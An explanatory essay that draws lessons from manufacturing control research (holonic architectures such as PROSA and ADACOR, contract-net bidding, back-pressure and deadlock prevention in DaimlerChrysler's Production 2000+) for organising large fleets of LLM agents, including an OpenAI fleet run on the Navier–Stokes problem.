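# What manufacturing control research teaches about autonomy and hierarchy in large AI agent fleets

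## Factory control, holons and LLM agent fleets

Manufacturing control turns a factory's orders into instructions for particular machines at particular times, and changes those instructions when something goes wrong. In the 1980s engineers gave much of this work to central computers, and in the 1990s a research community tried to spread it over many agents instead. In this literature, an agent is a software unit that observes, decides and acts on its own within limits that others set. The researchers mainly asked how much an agent should decide for itself and how much a superior should decide for it. Companies that run large numbers of AI agents on one task now face the same question, which the factory researchers began studying roughly three decades earlier.

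### What a shop-floor controller decides

A small workshop has a saw, two milling machines, a drill and an inspection bench. It has two orders to fill: forty pump housings due on Friday and ten brackets due on Wednesday. Every part is sawn, milled, drilled and inspected, in that sequence. Before work starts, a person or a program has to choose which mill to use for each order and when each step starts. *The Cell as Part of a Manufacturing System* (Jones and Saleh, 1990) lists what such a plan contains: the tasks that complete a job, the piece of equipment for each task, the constraints on the sequence of tasks, and proposed start and finish times.

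On Tuesday morning, the first mill breaks down with fifteen housings still unmilled. In Jones and Saleh's design, a scheduling function tries to resolve the problem within the existing plan. If it fails, a planning function changes job priorities or draws up a new plan. If no plan can meet the due dates, the controller informs its supervisor, and the two negotiate new dates, a different set of jobs, or both. A third function, regulation, passes instructions to the equipment and monitors progress. Regulation runs most often and planning least often.

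### From integrated factories to holons

Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) was the 1980s attempt to join automated workstations into whole automated factories. The results were disappointing, and two works give slightly different explanations. *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems* (Van Brussel and Valckenaers, 2017) attributes the problem to engineers designing each subsystem around assumptions about the larger system it would join. These assumptions conflicted when the subsystems were integrated. *Cooperative control in production and logistics* (Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues, 2015) puts more emphasis on the control structure. Integration often produced rigid central or hierarchical control, which could not cope with disturbances on the shop floor or frequent changes in demand.

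Hierarchy here means that higher units command lower ones. A good example is the Automated Manufacturing Research Facility at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Jones worked. It was a prototype factory for small batches, with robots, machining centers and an automated guided vehicle. The engineers designed four levels of control and had built three by 1990. One cell controller did all the planning and scheduling. Each workstation below it received one instruction at a time and broke it into steps for its machines, with little or no freedom in how it did this.

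Jones and Saleh found two weaknesses in most systems of this kind. The top level made all the decisions, so the lower controllers could hardly react to events around them. Data flowed only between a supervisor and its subordinates, so a broken communication link cut a workstation off from its chain of command and could quickly halt part or all of the system.

In the mid-1980s József Hatvany and Neil Duffie proposed replacing hierarchy with heterarchy, in which no unit holds a fixed position above the rest and all negotiate as equals over what to make, how and when. Jones and Saleh were unconvinced. They wrote that researchers had shown heterarchy working in the laboratory but not in a real factory. They also thought that one of the two complaints against hierarchy came from how older systems were wired. Those systems sent commands and data down the same physical wire, so data could go only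 where commands went. The American facility separated the two, which let any module exchange information with any other while commands still ran from supervisor to subordinate. The other complaint was that decisions piled up at the top, and the facility's engineers were by then starting to move some of them to lower levels.

Heterarchy had drawbacks too. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* says that a factory without central control loses the ability to load machines in a way that analysis shows to be optimal, along with a clean central record of where everything is. A decade after the first proposals, Duffie and Prabhu (1996), in *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems*, still listed cooperation between autonomous units and the potential for chaotic behavior among the open challenges. They could guarantee stability for the narrower problem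 of controlling when parts arrive at a machine.

The holonic programme started in the early 1990s as an attempt to keep the strengths of both arrangements. Bussmann and McFarlane (1999), in *Rationales for Holonic Manufacturing Control*, trace it to a proposal by Suda, who wanted to assemble factories from self-reliant building blocks. In 1992 an international research scheme called Intelligent Manufacturing Systems chose holonic manufacturing as one of six test cases and gave it a one-year feasibility study with five test beds. The results were good enough that it became a full international project in 1994, with over 30 academic and industrial partners from Australia, Canada, Europe, Japan and the United States, but factories were slower to take an interest.

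### Koestler's holon and Simon's watchmakers

The writer Arthur Koestler introduced the word "holon" in his 1967 book *The Ghost in the Machine*. It joins the Greek *holos*, whole, to the ending *-on*, which suggests a particle, as in proton. A holon is a whole in itself and also part of a larger unit, so it has autonomy within limits. Examples include a cell in an organ and a family in a tribe.

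Koestler (1969), in *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)*, divides what governs a holon into fixed rules and flexible strategies. The rules define which steps are permissible, and circumstances guide the choice among them. *Free Will in a Hierarchic Context* gives the example of a spider, which hangs its web from three, four or more points depending on the site, though the threads always meet at the same genetically fixed angles. Problems that exceed a holon's competence pass to a higher level. For example, a driver steers along a familiar road without thinking, but conscious attention takes over when a kitten runs out. Koestler also describes two opposite ways the balance between part and whole can fail. A part can escape control and assert itself at the expense of the whole, or the whole can erode the autonomy of its parts.

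Koestler was describing organisms and societies. He gave no procedure for finding the right balance or programming it, so the engineers who borrowed his vocabulary had to invent the mechanisms.

The argument for having such units came from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he puts it down unfinished. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added. Tempus then finishes a watch without interruption about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000).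 Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies per watch, but finishes nine out of ten at the first attempt. An interruption loses him only about five parts' worth of work, compared with about a hundred for Tempus. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to assemble a watch. The exact number matters little, and Simon warned against treating it as a serious estimate for biological evolution.

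Simon also explained why subassemblies make a system easier to control. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours, but between rooms only in days. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Over short periods each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Similarly, in the workshop, the drill's schedule depends on how many housings milling will deliver today, but not on how a mill cuts them.

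The parable doesn't show who should be in charge. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, even one where no part commands another, and kept "formal hierarchy" for systems with a boss. So his argument supports stable units with weak links between them, which is compatible with either a strict chain of command or a market of equals.

### One workshop under three kinds of control

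Go back to Tuesday morning, with the first mill out of action and the brackets due to reach milling after lunch.

Under hierarchical control, the mill's failure is reported to the cell controller, which holds the full list of orders. The controller compares due dates, assigns the brackets to the second mill, moves the fifteen housings to Wednesday, and sends out new commands. Both orders are on time. If the controller is down or overloaded that morning, the machines below it stand idle even if they work.

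Heterarchical control has no such controller. Each order and each machine has its own agent. *Holonic Manufacturing Systems* describes the usual form as a flat structure in which market mechanisms allocate the work, and credits it with being simple and fault-tolerant, since no agent needs to know the others in advance. The housing agent gets no answer from the first mill, asks the second, and books it from noon on Tuesday to noon on Wednesday. Production resumes within seconds. But the second mill is taken when the brackets arrive, so they miss their due date even though each agent did its own job correctly. The housings, which weren't due until Friday, finish early.

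In the workshop, holonic control might treat the milling section as one holon with two smaller holons inside it. A scheduler has already circulated a plan that advises making brackets before housings. When the first mill fails, the section reassigns its own work in line with that advice and reports to the rest of the shop that its capacity has halved. The scheduler issues a better plan when it has one. Higher levels advise but do not command in this arrangement, which Van Brussel and Valckenaers call a loose hierarchy. A holon can belong to several hierarchies at once or join one temporarily, and it does not rely on other holons functioning correctly.

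Holonic control aims to combine the best properties of hierarchical and heterarchical control, according to *Hierarchy in distributed shop floor control* (Bongaerts, Monostori and colleagues, 2000), and hierarchy was supposed to contribute predictability. Not everyone agrees that holonic designs achieve this combination. Sadik, Urban and Adel built a holonic cell, and in *Worker-Robot Cooperation and Integration into the Manufacturing Workcell* (2024) they rate the approach as very agile and robust but potentially less predictable than its rivals, because its decisions depend on negotiation.

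Engineers have not settled how much command a system can contain and still count as holonic. In *Holonic and multi-agent systems in industry*, Brennan describes a 2001 workshop where Paul Rogers presented a scheduling system for an electronics plant. Agents for each production line had considerable freedom, but agents for the whole area could force them to behave in a particular way. Rogers conceded that some people would call this "non-holonic". The two best-known blueprints, PROSA and ADACOR, also differ in the roles they give their higher units. Here, holonic control means any factory control built from holons to combine the predictability of hierarchy with the robustness of heterarchy, whether the upper levels only advise or can sometimes give binding orders.

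### What an LLM agent fleet is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes either a message or a request to use a tool, such as running code or opening a file. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and starts the loop again.

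An LLM agent fleet is many of these agents working at the same time for one owner or purpose. In a common layout, an orchestrator, which may be an LLM agent or an ordinary program, splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines the results. Workers often leave intermediate results in shared files for others to use. A human supervisor sets the goal and can step in.

A run from September 2026 shows how large such fleets have become. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a fleet of its agents settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics by proving that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and the successful group had about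 10,000 agents running at once. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents launched. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's models had benefited from Buckmaster's own unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work before its release.

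The run had elements of both hierarchy and heterarchy. Agents messaged freely within a group, but people directed the groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems once this one looked promising, and used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, which is the detail most relevant to factory control.

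The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output on this problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens. Most of the activity therefore seems to have happened inside individual agents, with comparatively little communication between them. This is the pattern one would expect of a nearly decomposable system, but such a crude average cannot show whether some agents communicated constantly and others hardly at all.

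### How the two worlds correspond

The comparison between factories and fleets rests on a handful of matching roles.

| Factory | LLM agent fleet | Role in both |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Task | The work someone wants finished |
| Machine | Worker agent | Capacity that carries out a piece of work |
| Buffer of waiting parts | Queue of waiting tasks or messages | Holds work until capacity is free |
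| Schedule | Plan | Sets who does what, and in which sequence |
| Cell controller | Orchestrator | Splits and assigns the work |
| Inspection | Test, proof checker or reviewer | Catches faulty work |

An order in a holonic factory corresponds only loosely to a task in an LLM agent fleet. The order is usually an agent itself. In Van Brussel and Valckenaers's design, it is responsible for finding machines and reserving time on them, while each machine's agent keeps its own agenda and decides how to arrange the requests it receives. A task in an LLM agent fleet is more often a piece of text that the orchestrator or a worker manages.

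Three differences limit how far factory results carry over. The first is that LLM agents are easy to copy. A workshop that needs more milling capacity has to buy a mill or run its existing ones longer, and Bussmann and McFarlane note that they can't run more than 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The operator of a fleet can start another copy. OpenAI also switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through the run, which is a bit like replacing every machine in a plant during a shift. A fleet is still limited by its computing budget, as the $15 million shows, and by whatever the copies must share, such as a human reviewer or a file that only one of them can safely edit at a time. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a second copy's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

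LLM agents also exchange natural language, whereas factory agents mostly send messages whose form and meaning a programmer fixed in advance, such as a request for an operation, a finish time or a reservation. Free text can convey information that nobody foresaw, such as the insights that OpenAI moved between groups, which could hardly have fit a predefined format. But it can also be vague, and the receiving agent may act on a misreading without either agent noticing. A factory protocol that relies on numeric bids therefore needs rechecking if agents bid in free text.

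Finally, an LLM agent's finished work may be wrong without any sensor detecting it. The American test factory had inspection workstations and a coordinate measuring machine, which could detect a hole in the wrong place. A report containing an invented figure looks much like an accurate one, and other agents may build on it, whereas Hora's method depended on subassemblies that stayed sound on the shelf. Mathematics is unusually well placed because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Translating the fluid-motion proof into that language and verifying it took another 17 hours after the 88. Most of the work that companies want from agents, such as market analyses and legal memos, has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to read it.

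## How holonic systems divide decisions among agents

The best-known proposal for which holons a factory should have, and what each should control, is PROSA, named for its product, resource, order and staff holons. Van Brussel, Wyns and colleagues at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium described it in *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998). In *Evolution of holonic control architectures towards Industry 4.0* (2018), Cardin, Derigent and Trentesaux called it the most cited design of its kind, with over 1,700 references by late 2017.

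### What each PROSA holon knows and decides

PROSA separates three matters that a central controller handles together: how to make a product, what each machine can do, and how a particular order gets finished.

A product holon covers the first of these. Each kind of product has its own, so the workshop has one for pump housings and one for brackets. It holds the recipe, which consists of the operations, machine settings and quality requirements. It determines which operations may come next for a part in a given state, but not when they happen. There may be several options. For example, in a freight version of the system that Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe, a container on a trailer can go straight to its destination or to a hub for transfer to a train or ship.

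A resource holon consists of a machine and the software that controls it. It keeps a record of the machine's current state, abilities and limits, neighbors on the shop floor, and agenda of future jobs. It decides the order of those jobs, for example by grouping similar parts. It also answers what-if questions, such as when a batch would be finished if it arrived at two o'clock.

Anything scarce that agents have to share can be a resource, including a loading dock or a patch of floor. The Leuven group tested this with two autonomous wheelchairs that had to pass through a narrow corridor in opposite directions. Without coordination, both entered at almost the same time and got in each other's way. The researchers then gave the corridor a holon with its own agenda, and each wheelchair waited outside until it had a slot.

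An order holon is responsible for one order. It tracks where the parts are and which steps they have been through. It looks for routes through the shop, picks the best by its own standard, and reserves time on the machines. The holon for a rush order might pick the route that finishes earliest, while one for an ordinary order might pick a route that finishes close to the due date.

This split limits how far a change spreads. If the workshop buys a third mill, it adds a resource holon without changing the recipes, and an engineer can change the recipe for brackets without changing the mills' software.

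But none of these holons looks after the shop as a whole, because each order pursues its own goal. A staff holon can fill that gap. It might run a scheduling algorithm over all the orders at once, or pass on an experienced planner's judgment. Order holons try to follow its plan, and depart from it only if they find a significantly better route or the plan becomes impossible. Van Brussel and Valckenaers made the staff holon an adviser so that the shop could use central calculation without the rigidity of a hierarchy. If the scheduler crashes, the orders and machines can carry on without it. However, each order judges "significantly better" from its own position, so a departure from the plan may help that order and delay another.

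Some later designs do without the staff holon. Cardin and colleagues describe one, PROSIS, whose designers wanted no unit to be subordinate to any other. They replaced the staff holon with one that simulates how the shop will develop from its present state.

### One order and a broken mill

The order for forty pump housings reaches the workshop on Monday. Its order holon gets the permitted operations from the product holon, then simulates the whole job by sending what-if queries to the saw, the mills, the drill and the inspection bench. It reserves the first mill until Wednesday morning and the drill for Wednesday afternoon. The holon for the ten-bracket order has already reserved the second mill for Tuesday afternoon and evening. Just before milling starts, the product holon sends the first mill its cutting settings.

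On Tuesday morning the first mill breaks down with fifteen housings unmilled, and its resource holon records the breakdown. The order holon rechecks its route at regular intervals even after making reservations, and at the next check the first mill can't offer a finish time. The recipe still requires milling, so the order holon tries the second mill. That mill's agenda is full until Tuesday night, and it offers a slot from Wednesday morning to Thursday morning. The order holon accepts and books the drill and the inspection bench for later on Thursday, so the housings will still be ready by Friday.

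The old slot on the drill soon becomes available to other orders without anyone cancelling it, because reservations expire unless the order holon keeps confirming them. The staff holon's plan still assigns the housings to the broken mill, so the order holon ignores that part until a new plan arrives. If the breakdown also ruined the housing that was in the mill, the order holon starts a replacement at the saw.

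The brackets are also on time, because their order had reserved the second mill in advance. In the market version of this breakdown, no order had booked ahead and the brackets were late. The earliest PROSA systems also lacked advance reservations. Van Brussel and Valckenaers compare the orders in those systems to cars on a road, each finding its own way from station to station without a view of the overall traffic. Look-ahead and expiring reservations came later, with swarms of lightweight "ant" agents known as a delegate multi-agent system (D-MAS).

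### Building larger holons from smaller ones

Holons can combine into larger holons of the same type. Van Brussel and Valckenaers give the example of a network of factories that harden metal parts in furnaces. To the rest of the network, each factory appears as a single resource holon that offers all the services of its equipment. A batch of parts is matched first with a factory and then with a furnace inside it. Factories can join or leave the network, and they don't have to reveal sensitive details to the other members.

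This works because holons of the same type have similar interfaces, whatever they contain. A request for hardening looks much the same whether it goes to one furnace or to a site with twenty. Two mills could also act as one resource for a large order and separate afterwards.

### ADACOR and its supervisor

ADACOR is a Portuguese design that came a few years after PROSA. Leitão and Restivo describe its four types of holon in *Towards Autonomy, Self-Organisation and Learning in Holonic Manufacturing*. Product holons hold recipes, task holons manage individual orders, and operational holons represent machines and workers. These three closely match PROSA's product, order and resource holons. The fourth type, the supervisor, coordinates a group of other holons.

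When nothing has gone wrong, a supervisor calculates an optimized schedule for its group and proposes it to the task and operational holons. Each operational holon has an autonomy setting, which is normally low, so it usually accepts. If it rejects a job, the supervisor reschedules. According to Leitão's project page, *ADACOR*, the system also records rejections and uses them to improve later schedules. Once the work is allocated, task and operational holons deal with each other directly, for instance to check whether a machine has room for more waiting parts. After a disturbance, the autonomy setting rises temporarily, and the holons rearrange the work without the supervisor.

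Leitão and Restivo distinguish the supervisor from PROSA's staff holon, although *Holonic Manufacturing Systems* treats them as the same. The supervisor's duties support the distinction, because a supervisor forms a group and offers the group's combined services to the rest of the factory, while a staff holon gives advice. A manufacturing cell, for example, is an operational holon containing several machines and one supervisor that controls the cell. Supervisors can coordinate other supervisors, so a factory can have several levels of them.

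The two designs differ less on whether holons must obey the supervisor. *Alignment of ADACOR Holonic Architecture with RAMI4.0 and Industry 5.0 Principles* (Leitao and Barbosa, 2025) still describes the supervisor's schedules as advice that other holons may reject. A higher holon can also influence lower ones by narrowing their options. *Industry 4.0* (Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux, 2020) gives the example of a supervisor that removes a machine from the permitted choices because maintenance is coming up, leaving the lower holons to choose freely among the remaining machines.

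### Why mirror real things?

PROSA's designers built the control system from parts that represent mills and orders, rather than functions such as scheduling and monitoring, because users' requirements change often while the things a program deals with change slowly. Van Brussel and Valckenaers trace this reasoning to the software designer Jackson, who modeled those things first, kept the model consistent with reality, and added the functions on top. A workshop's priorities may shift from due dates this year to energy costs next year, but it will probably still have mills and orders.

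Monostori and colleagues, including Valckenaers, argue that a control system that mirrors the factory can in principle grow without limit, because the reality it copies already scales to the size of the universe. They write that any division by function or role is inferior in this respect. The argument doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion. The size of the universe suggests that a description can keep growing by adding parts, but it doesn't show that the parts can keep reaching good agreements as their number grows. A control system with a faithful model of a thousand machines still needs a way to decide which order gets which machine.

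Van Brussel and Valckenaers are more moderate. They recommend dividing by function when a system must work soon, run efficiently and meet only its original requirements, citing cars and chemical plants as examples. Mirroring suits systems that will have to change in ways nobody can foresee.

"Product", "resource" and "order" are categories, even though they sound like roles. Each holon within them stands for something in particular, such as the second mill or Monday's order for housings. The staff holon is an exception because it exists only to perform a function, but it is optional. ADACOR relies more heavily on such units. Leitao and Barbosa point out that neither its task holons nor its supervisors have a physical counterpart. A task holon at least corresponds to a customer's order, whereas a supervisor represents only the work of coordination.

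### One owner for each fact

Mirroring makes it easier to follow a second rule, that every fact should have one owner. Engineers call this a single source of truth. Monostori and colleagues compare it to a map on which only the entry for a bridge has to change when that bridge collapses. Similarly, when the first mill broke down, only its own holon had to record the failure.

The drawback is that each holon starts with only local information and has to get everything else from other owners, whose answers can go out of date before it acts on them. One remedy is to make reservations expire, so that outdated claims disappear without anyone having to find and correct them.

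*KAPPS* (Hoffmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) presents a control system for factories that rebuild used products, where every part arrives in a different condition. A shared database of things and the relations between them holds the official state of the whole factory. It is meant to prevent separate services from acting on outdated information in ways that conflict with the factory's actual state. For the same reason, the database enforces physical limits, for example by rejecting an update that moves a part directly between two stations that aren't next to each other. The team tried the design in two laboratory set-ups, a robotic disassembly cell and a network of conveyors.

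PROSA and KAPPS are both designed to keep one authoritative version of each fact, but they store it in different places. A shared database makes facts easier to check against each other, but also makes every service depend on it.

### What PROSA leaves out

PROSA is a reference architecture, a set of principles for designing systems of a certain kind. Van Brussel and Valckenaers compare it to medieval guilds' knowledge of how to build Gothic cathedrals, as opposed to a particular cathedral such as Chartres. Monostori and colleagues describe PROSA as "unfinished business" that leaves most of the design work to whoever builds the system. It doesn't specify how an order should choose between routes, or which order a mill should process first. ADACOR and several other designs fill in some of these gaps.

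The division of a PROSA-based system into holons is hard to evaluate, because the system's good or bad performance could come from that division or from the rules its builders added. *Holonic Manufacturing Systems* reports that engineers had built almost all holonic applications without a design method, and that probably no two had used the same one.

### Roles and objects in LLM agent fleets

Many LLM agent fleets divide work by role. A planner breaks a request into steps, a coder writes the program, and a reviewer looks for mistakes. The alternative is to give each agent a particular thing to look after, such as a software module, a document or a customer.

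A large fleet will probably need to divide some work by object even if it also has roles, because three roles provide work for only three agents. If a company wants thirty coding agents, it has to decide which of them changes which files, and giving each a module is an obvious way to do it. In OpenAI's fluid-motion run, for instance, staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents.

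The rule of one owner per fact may matter even more for LLM agents than for machines. The record an LLM agent works from doesn't update when a file it has read changes. Suppose a payments module switches from reporting prices in dollars to reporting them in cents. A coder that read the module before the change may write an invoice program that charges customers a hundred times too much. If one agent owns the module, other agents at least know where to check before they rely on it. It's safer still to keep the fact in a file that only the owner may edit, because an LLM agent can misreport what its record contains.

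But one agent per module isn't enough. Adding a second currency, for example, might require changes to the database, the payments module and the invoices. Each module's agent could do its own part correctly while no agent checks that a customer can pay in euros. PROSA deals with this by having order holons as well as resource holons, so a fleet that copied it would also need an agent for each change, to follow it through every module it affects.

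Van Brussel and Valckenaers later gave PROSA's holons more general names, based on activities and resources, because the manufacturing terms didn't suit robots. The original terms can still be translated for a software project:

| PROSA holon | In the workshop | In a software project |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Recipe for pump housings | Procedure for fixing a bug |
| Order | Monday's forty housings | One particular bug fix |
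| Resource | Mill, drill, inspection bench | Module, test server, reviewer |
| Staff | Scheduler | Planner that suggests priorities |

In this translation the reviewer is a resource, much like the inspection bench. This preserves one advantage of roles, since the agent that wrote the code isn't the only one to judge it. Treating the reviewer as a resource also gives them an agenda, which is useful if the reviewer is a person with limited time. The planner becomes an adviser, so agents can keep working when its plan turns out to be wrong.

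The analogy is weakest for software modules. A mill keeps the same function for decades, but programmers can merge two modules in an afternoon, and the agents' responsibilities then have to change too. Customers and signed contracts are more stable, so the argument for dividing by object is stronger for them. For a single short job, such as writing one report, dividing by role may well be better, for the same reason that Van Brussel and Valckenaers accept functional design for a car.

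Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025) apply holonic ideas directly to LLM agents in *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*. Their design has supervisor, planner, task and resource holons, each of which uses an LLM for its reasoning. An earlier version had a single central language module, which they dropped because it conflicted with the holons' autonomy. In their example of the new version, a passenger crosses a city by self-driving car and air taxi, and the passenger and each vehicle have their own holons. One supervisor receives the request and works out a plan with two other supervisors, each responsible for part of the transport system. The plan is a drive, a flight and another drive, and each stage is divided into smaller tasks, such as driving fifty meters along a particular street.

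This is a mixture of both kinds of division. The vehicles and the passenger are real things, while the planner is a role of the kind that Monostori and colleagues consider inferior. Ashfaq and colleagues present the journey as an illustration and propose ways to evaluate efficiency and scalability, but they leave the tests to future work, so the paper doesn't show whether the mixture helps. A useful test would be to give two fleets the same model, budget and software project, divide one by role and the other by module and change, and then alter the requirements halfway through. If mirroring real things works better, the fleet divided by module and change should have less work to redo.

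## Allocating work by bidding without jams or deadlocks

PROSA doesn't specify how an order's agent should choose between two mills that could both do the job. Many factory researchers used bidding, in which the machines' agents make offers and the order's agent picks one. Bidding needs no central scheduler, and each offer comes from the agent with the most recent information about its machine. But a factory that uses bidding can still jam when too much work enters it, or stop completely when machines wait for each other. DaimlerChrysler's Production 2000+, a system for making engine parts, dealt with both problems, and its designers published enough detail to follow it step by step.

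### The contract net

The usual bidding procedure is the contract net, which Smith (1980) designed in *The Contract Net Protocol* for networks of computers that solve a problem together. An agent with a task to hand out acts as the manager and announces it. Agents that can do the task send bids, and the manager awards it to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor. These roles are temporary. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of those parts.

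An announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include, and a deadline. In Smith's example of a network that tracks road traffic, managers that needed sensor readings asked each bidder for its position and types of sensor, then chose a set of bidders that covered their area. Each sensor bid to the nearest manager to reduce communication problems. Smith counted it as an advantage that the protocol could serve both sides' preferences.

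Only idle agents could bid, partly to keep them from bidding on far more work than they could handle. But a manager who received no bids couldn't tell whether every agent was busy or none was capable. Smith therefore let managers request an immediate reply of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". The manager could then announce the task again later if every agent was busy, or relax the conditions if every agent was ineligible. When the whole network was overloaded, agents with free time announced their availability instead, and managers offered them tasks.

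Bussmann (2003), in *An Agent-Oriented Design Methodology for Production Control*, traces the contract net's use in factories to 1985. That year, Parunak and colleagues presented YAMS, in which a plant announced jobs to its sections, and Shaw and Whinston began work on bidding between groups of machines. In Shaw and Whinston's simulations, bidding outperformed a central scheduler every time. Bussmann attributes this to the bidders having the latest shop-floor data, while the scheduler relied on a copy. If he is right, a central scheduler with fresher data would presumably have done better.

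### How Production 2000+ assigns work

Production 2000+ made cylinder heads, the large metal castings that sit on top of an engine block. Its computer-controlled machines stood along conveyors. At least two machines could perform each operation, so a single breakdown never stopped production. The conveyors ran forward, backward and into each machine, which let a workpiece bypass any machine or circle until there was room for it.

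Bussmann and Schild (2000), in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, describe the control system. Every workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has its own agent, and nobody plans a workpiece's route in advance. Instead, the workpiece holds an auction when it enters the system and another each time it leaves a machine. In its basic form, the auction has three steps:

1. **Call.** The workpiece sends a list of its remaining operations to every machine that could come next in the normal direction of flow.
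2. **Bid.** A machine replies if it can do the first operation on the list and has room. Its bid states how many workpieces it already has, and how many of the listed operations it could do in a row.
3. **Award.** The workpiece chooses the machine that has the fewest workpieces. If there is a tie, it chooses the one that can do the most operations. If there are no bids, it repeats the call.

The number of workpieces in a bid is the size of the machine's virtual buffer, which includes work the machine hasn't finished and finished work that doesn't have a next machine yet. Each machine's buffer has an upper limit, which should be no higher than the number of workpieces that fit on its stretch of conveyor. A machine at its limit doesn't bid.

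A machine may bid even while it is broken, because the auction is for future work and the fault may be fixed by the time the workpiece arrives. If the machine stays broken, it finishes nothing, so its virtual buffer soon fills up and it stops bidding, which limits the harm.

The switches choose the route to the winning machine separately. If the direct route is blocked, a switch sends the workpiece another way and raises its priority by one so that it doesn't circle indefinitely.

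### One auction with three machines

Suppose a cylinder head needs milling and then drilling. Three machines could do the milling, and each has a limit of four workpieces.

| Machine | Unfinished work | Finished, no next machine | Virtual buffer | Operations it can do | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | Milling | 2 workpieces, 1 operation |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | Milling, drilling | 2 workpieces, 2 operations |
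| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | Milling, drilling | None |

A and B have equally full buffers, so B wins because it can do both operations. B now has three workpieces and A has two. If an identical head holds an auction a moment later, A wins because the rule puts an even workload ahead of saving a trip, although that head will then need another auction for its drilling.

Machine C shows why the buffer includes finished work. Three finished workpieces are stuck there, and a new one would probably get stuck behind them. If the auction counted only unfinished work, Machine C would look like a good choice because it has only one workpiece left to process.

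### How a bottleneck reaches the loading station

Suppose the next stage after drilling is washing, and the washing machines slow to half speed. Their buffers fill and they stop bidding. Drilled heads then get no offers, so they stay in the virtual buffers of the machines that drilled them. Those machines also reach their limits and stop bidding, until eventually no machine bids for new castings at the loading station. After that, a casting can enter only when a place becomes free, which happens at the speed of the washing machines. This rule is called back-pressure. An overloaded unit stops accepting work, so the slowdown travels back to the source. When the washing machines recover, they bid more often and the loading station speeds up again.

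The limits on the virtual buffers are meant to slow the intake of new castings before the conveyors jam. Full conveyors would also hold back new castings, but Bussmann and Schild argue that by then the conveyors have jammed, and that a jam can reduce output long after the original fault is gone.

YAMS already had a related rule, under which its transport agents forwarded a pallet only if the next stretch had fewer than a set number of pallets. This slowed the flow to match a disturbed cell. In Production 2000+, the pressure also depends on where each workpiece can go next. If washing slows down, it affects only machines with workpieces that need washing next, and the engineers don't have to specify in advance which machines those are.

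### Breaking a circular wait

The basic auction can fail if workpieces can move backward, for example for repairs. Suppose a mill and a drill are each at their limit of four workpieces. The mill has a finished head that can go only to the drill, and the drill has a head that must return to the mill. Neither machine has room, so neither bids, and both heads wait forever. This is a deadlock, in which each agent in a circle waits for another to act first.

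To prevent it, the engineers first define a main direction of flow that contains no loops, such as mill to drill to washer. They allow backward moves only between machines that the main flow already connects in the forward direction. Workpieces now invite bids from machines in both directions. Full machines also bid, but they include an overflow warning.

A workpiece may accept a bid with a warning only if every bid it has received carries one and no machine further forward has bid at all. The chosen machine must then take the workpiece despite being full. Bussmann and Schild call this an enforcement award. In the example, the head that needs repair goes to the mill, leaving the mill with five workpieces and the drill with three. The drill can then accept the mill's finished head, which brings both machines back to four.

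Bussmann and Schild prove that this rule prevents every deadlock of this kind. A full machine must accept a workpiece moving backward, so it can block only workpieces moving forward. A circle of machines that all block each other would therefore have to consist entirely of forward moves, which is impossible because the main flow has no loops.

An enforcement award is useful only if there is physically room for the extra workpiece. During the exchange above, the two machines' total stayed at eight, the sum of their limits. Bussmann and Schild prove that the total never exceeds this sum if each loop has a single point of entry, at the machine where the backward move ends. Here, that machine is the mill. If workpieces from outside the loop could also go straight to the drill, one might take the place the drill had just freed, and the total would rise to nine. This can't happen when the mill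 is the only entrance, because the mill is over its limit and accepts no workpieces from outside.

The proofs don't guarantee that every workpiece gets served. One could keep losing out to others while the plant as a whole keeps moving. Bussmann and Schild suggest either a waiting queue at each machine or budgets that workpieces can spend on priority. The budgets would need a central board showing all bids, so only the queues keep the system fully decentralized.

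### Simulated and real throughput

DaimlerChrysler tested the system in simulations that used real product types, processing times and patterns of machine failure. A typical run simulated 63 hours of production on 36 machines, arranged in four blocks of identical machines. In that run, the system produced 70.54 workpieces an hour, about 99.7% of the theoretical optimum of 70.73.

Production lines at the time achieved at most 75% of their theoretical throughput. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the auctions, because the new plant also had spare machines for each operation and conveyors that could bypass a broken machine. Running a central scheduler on the same layout would have been a fairer test.

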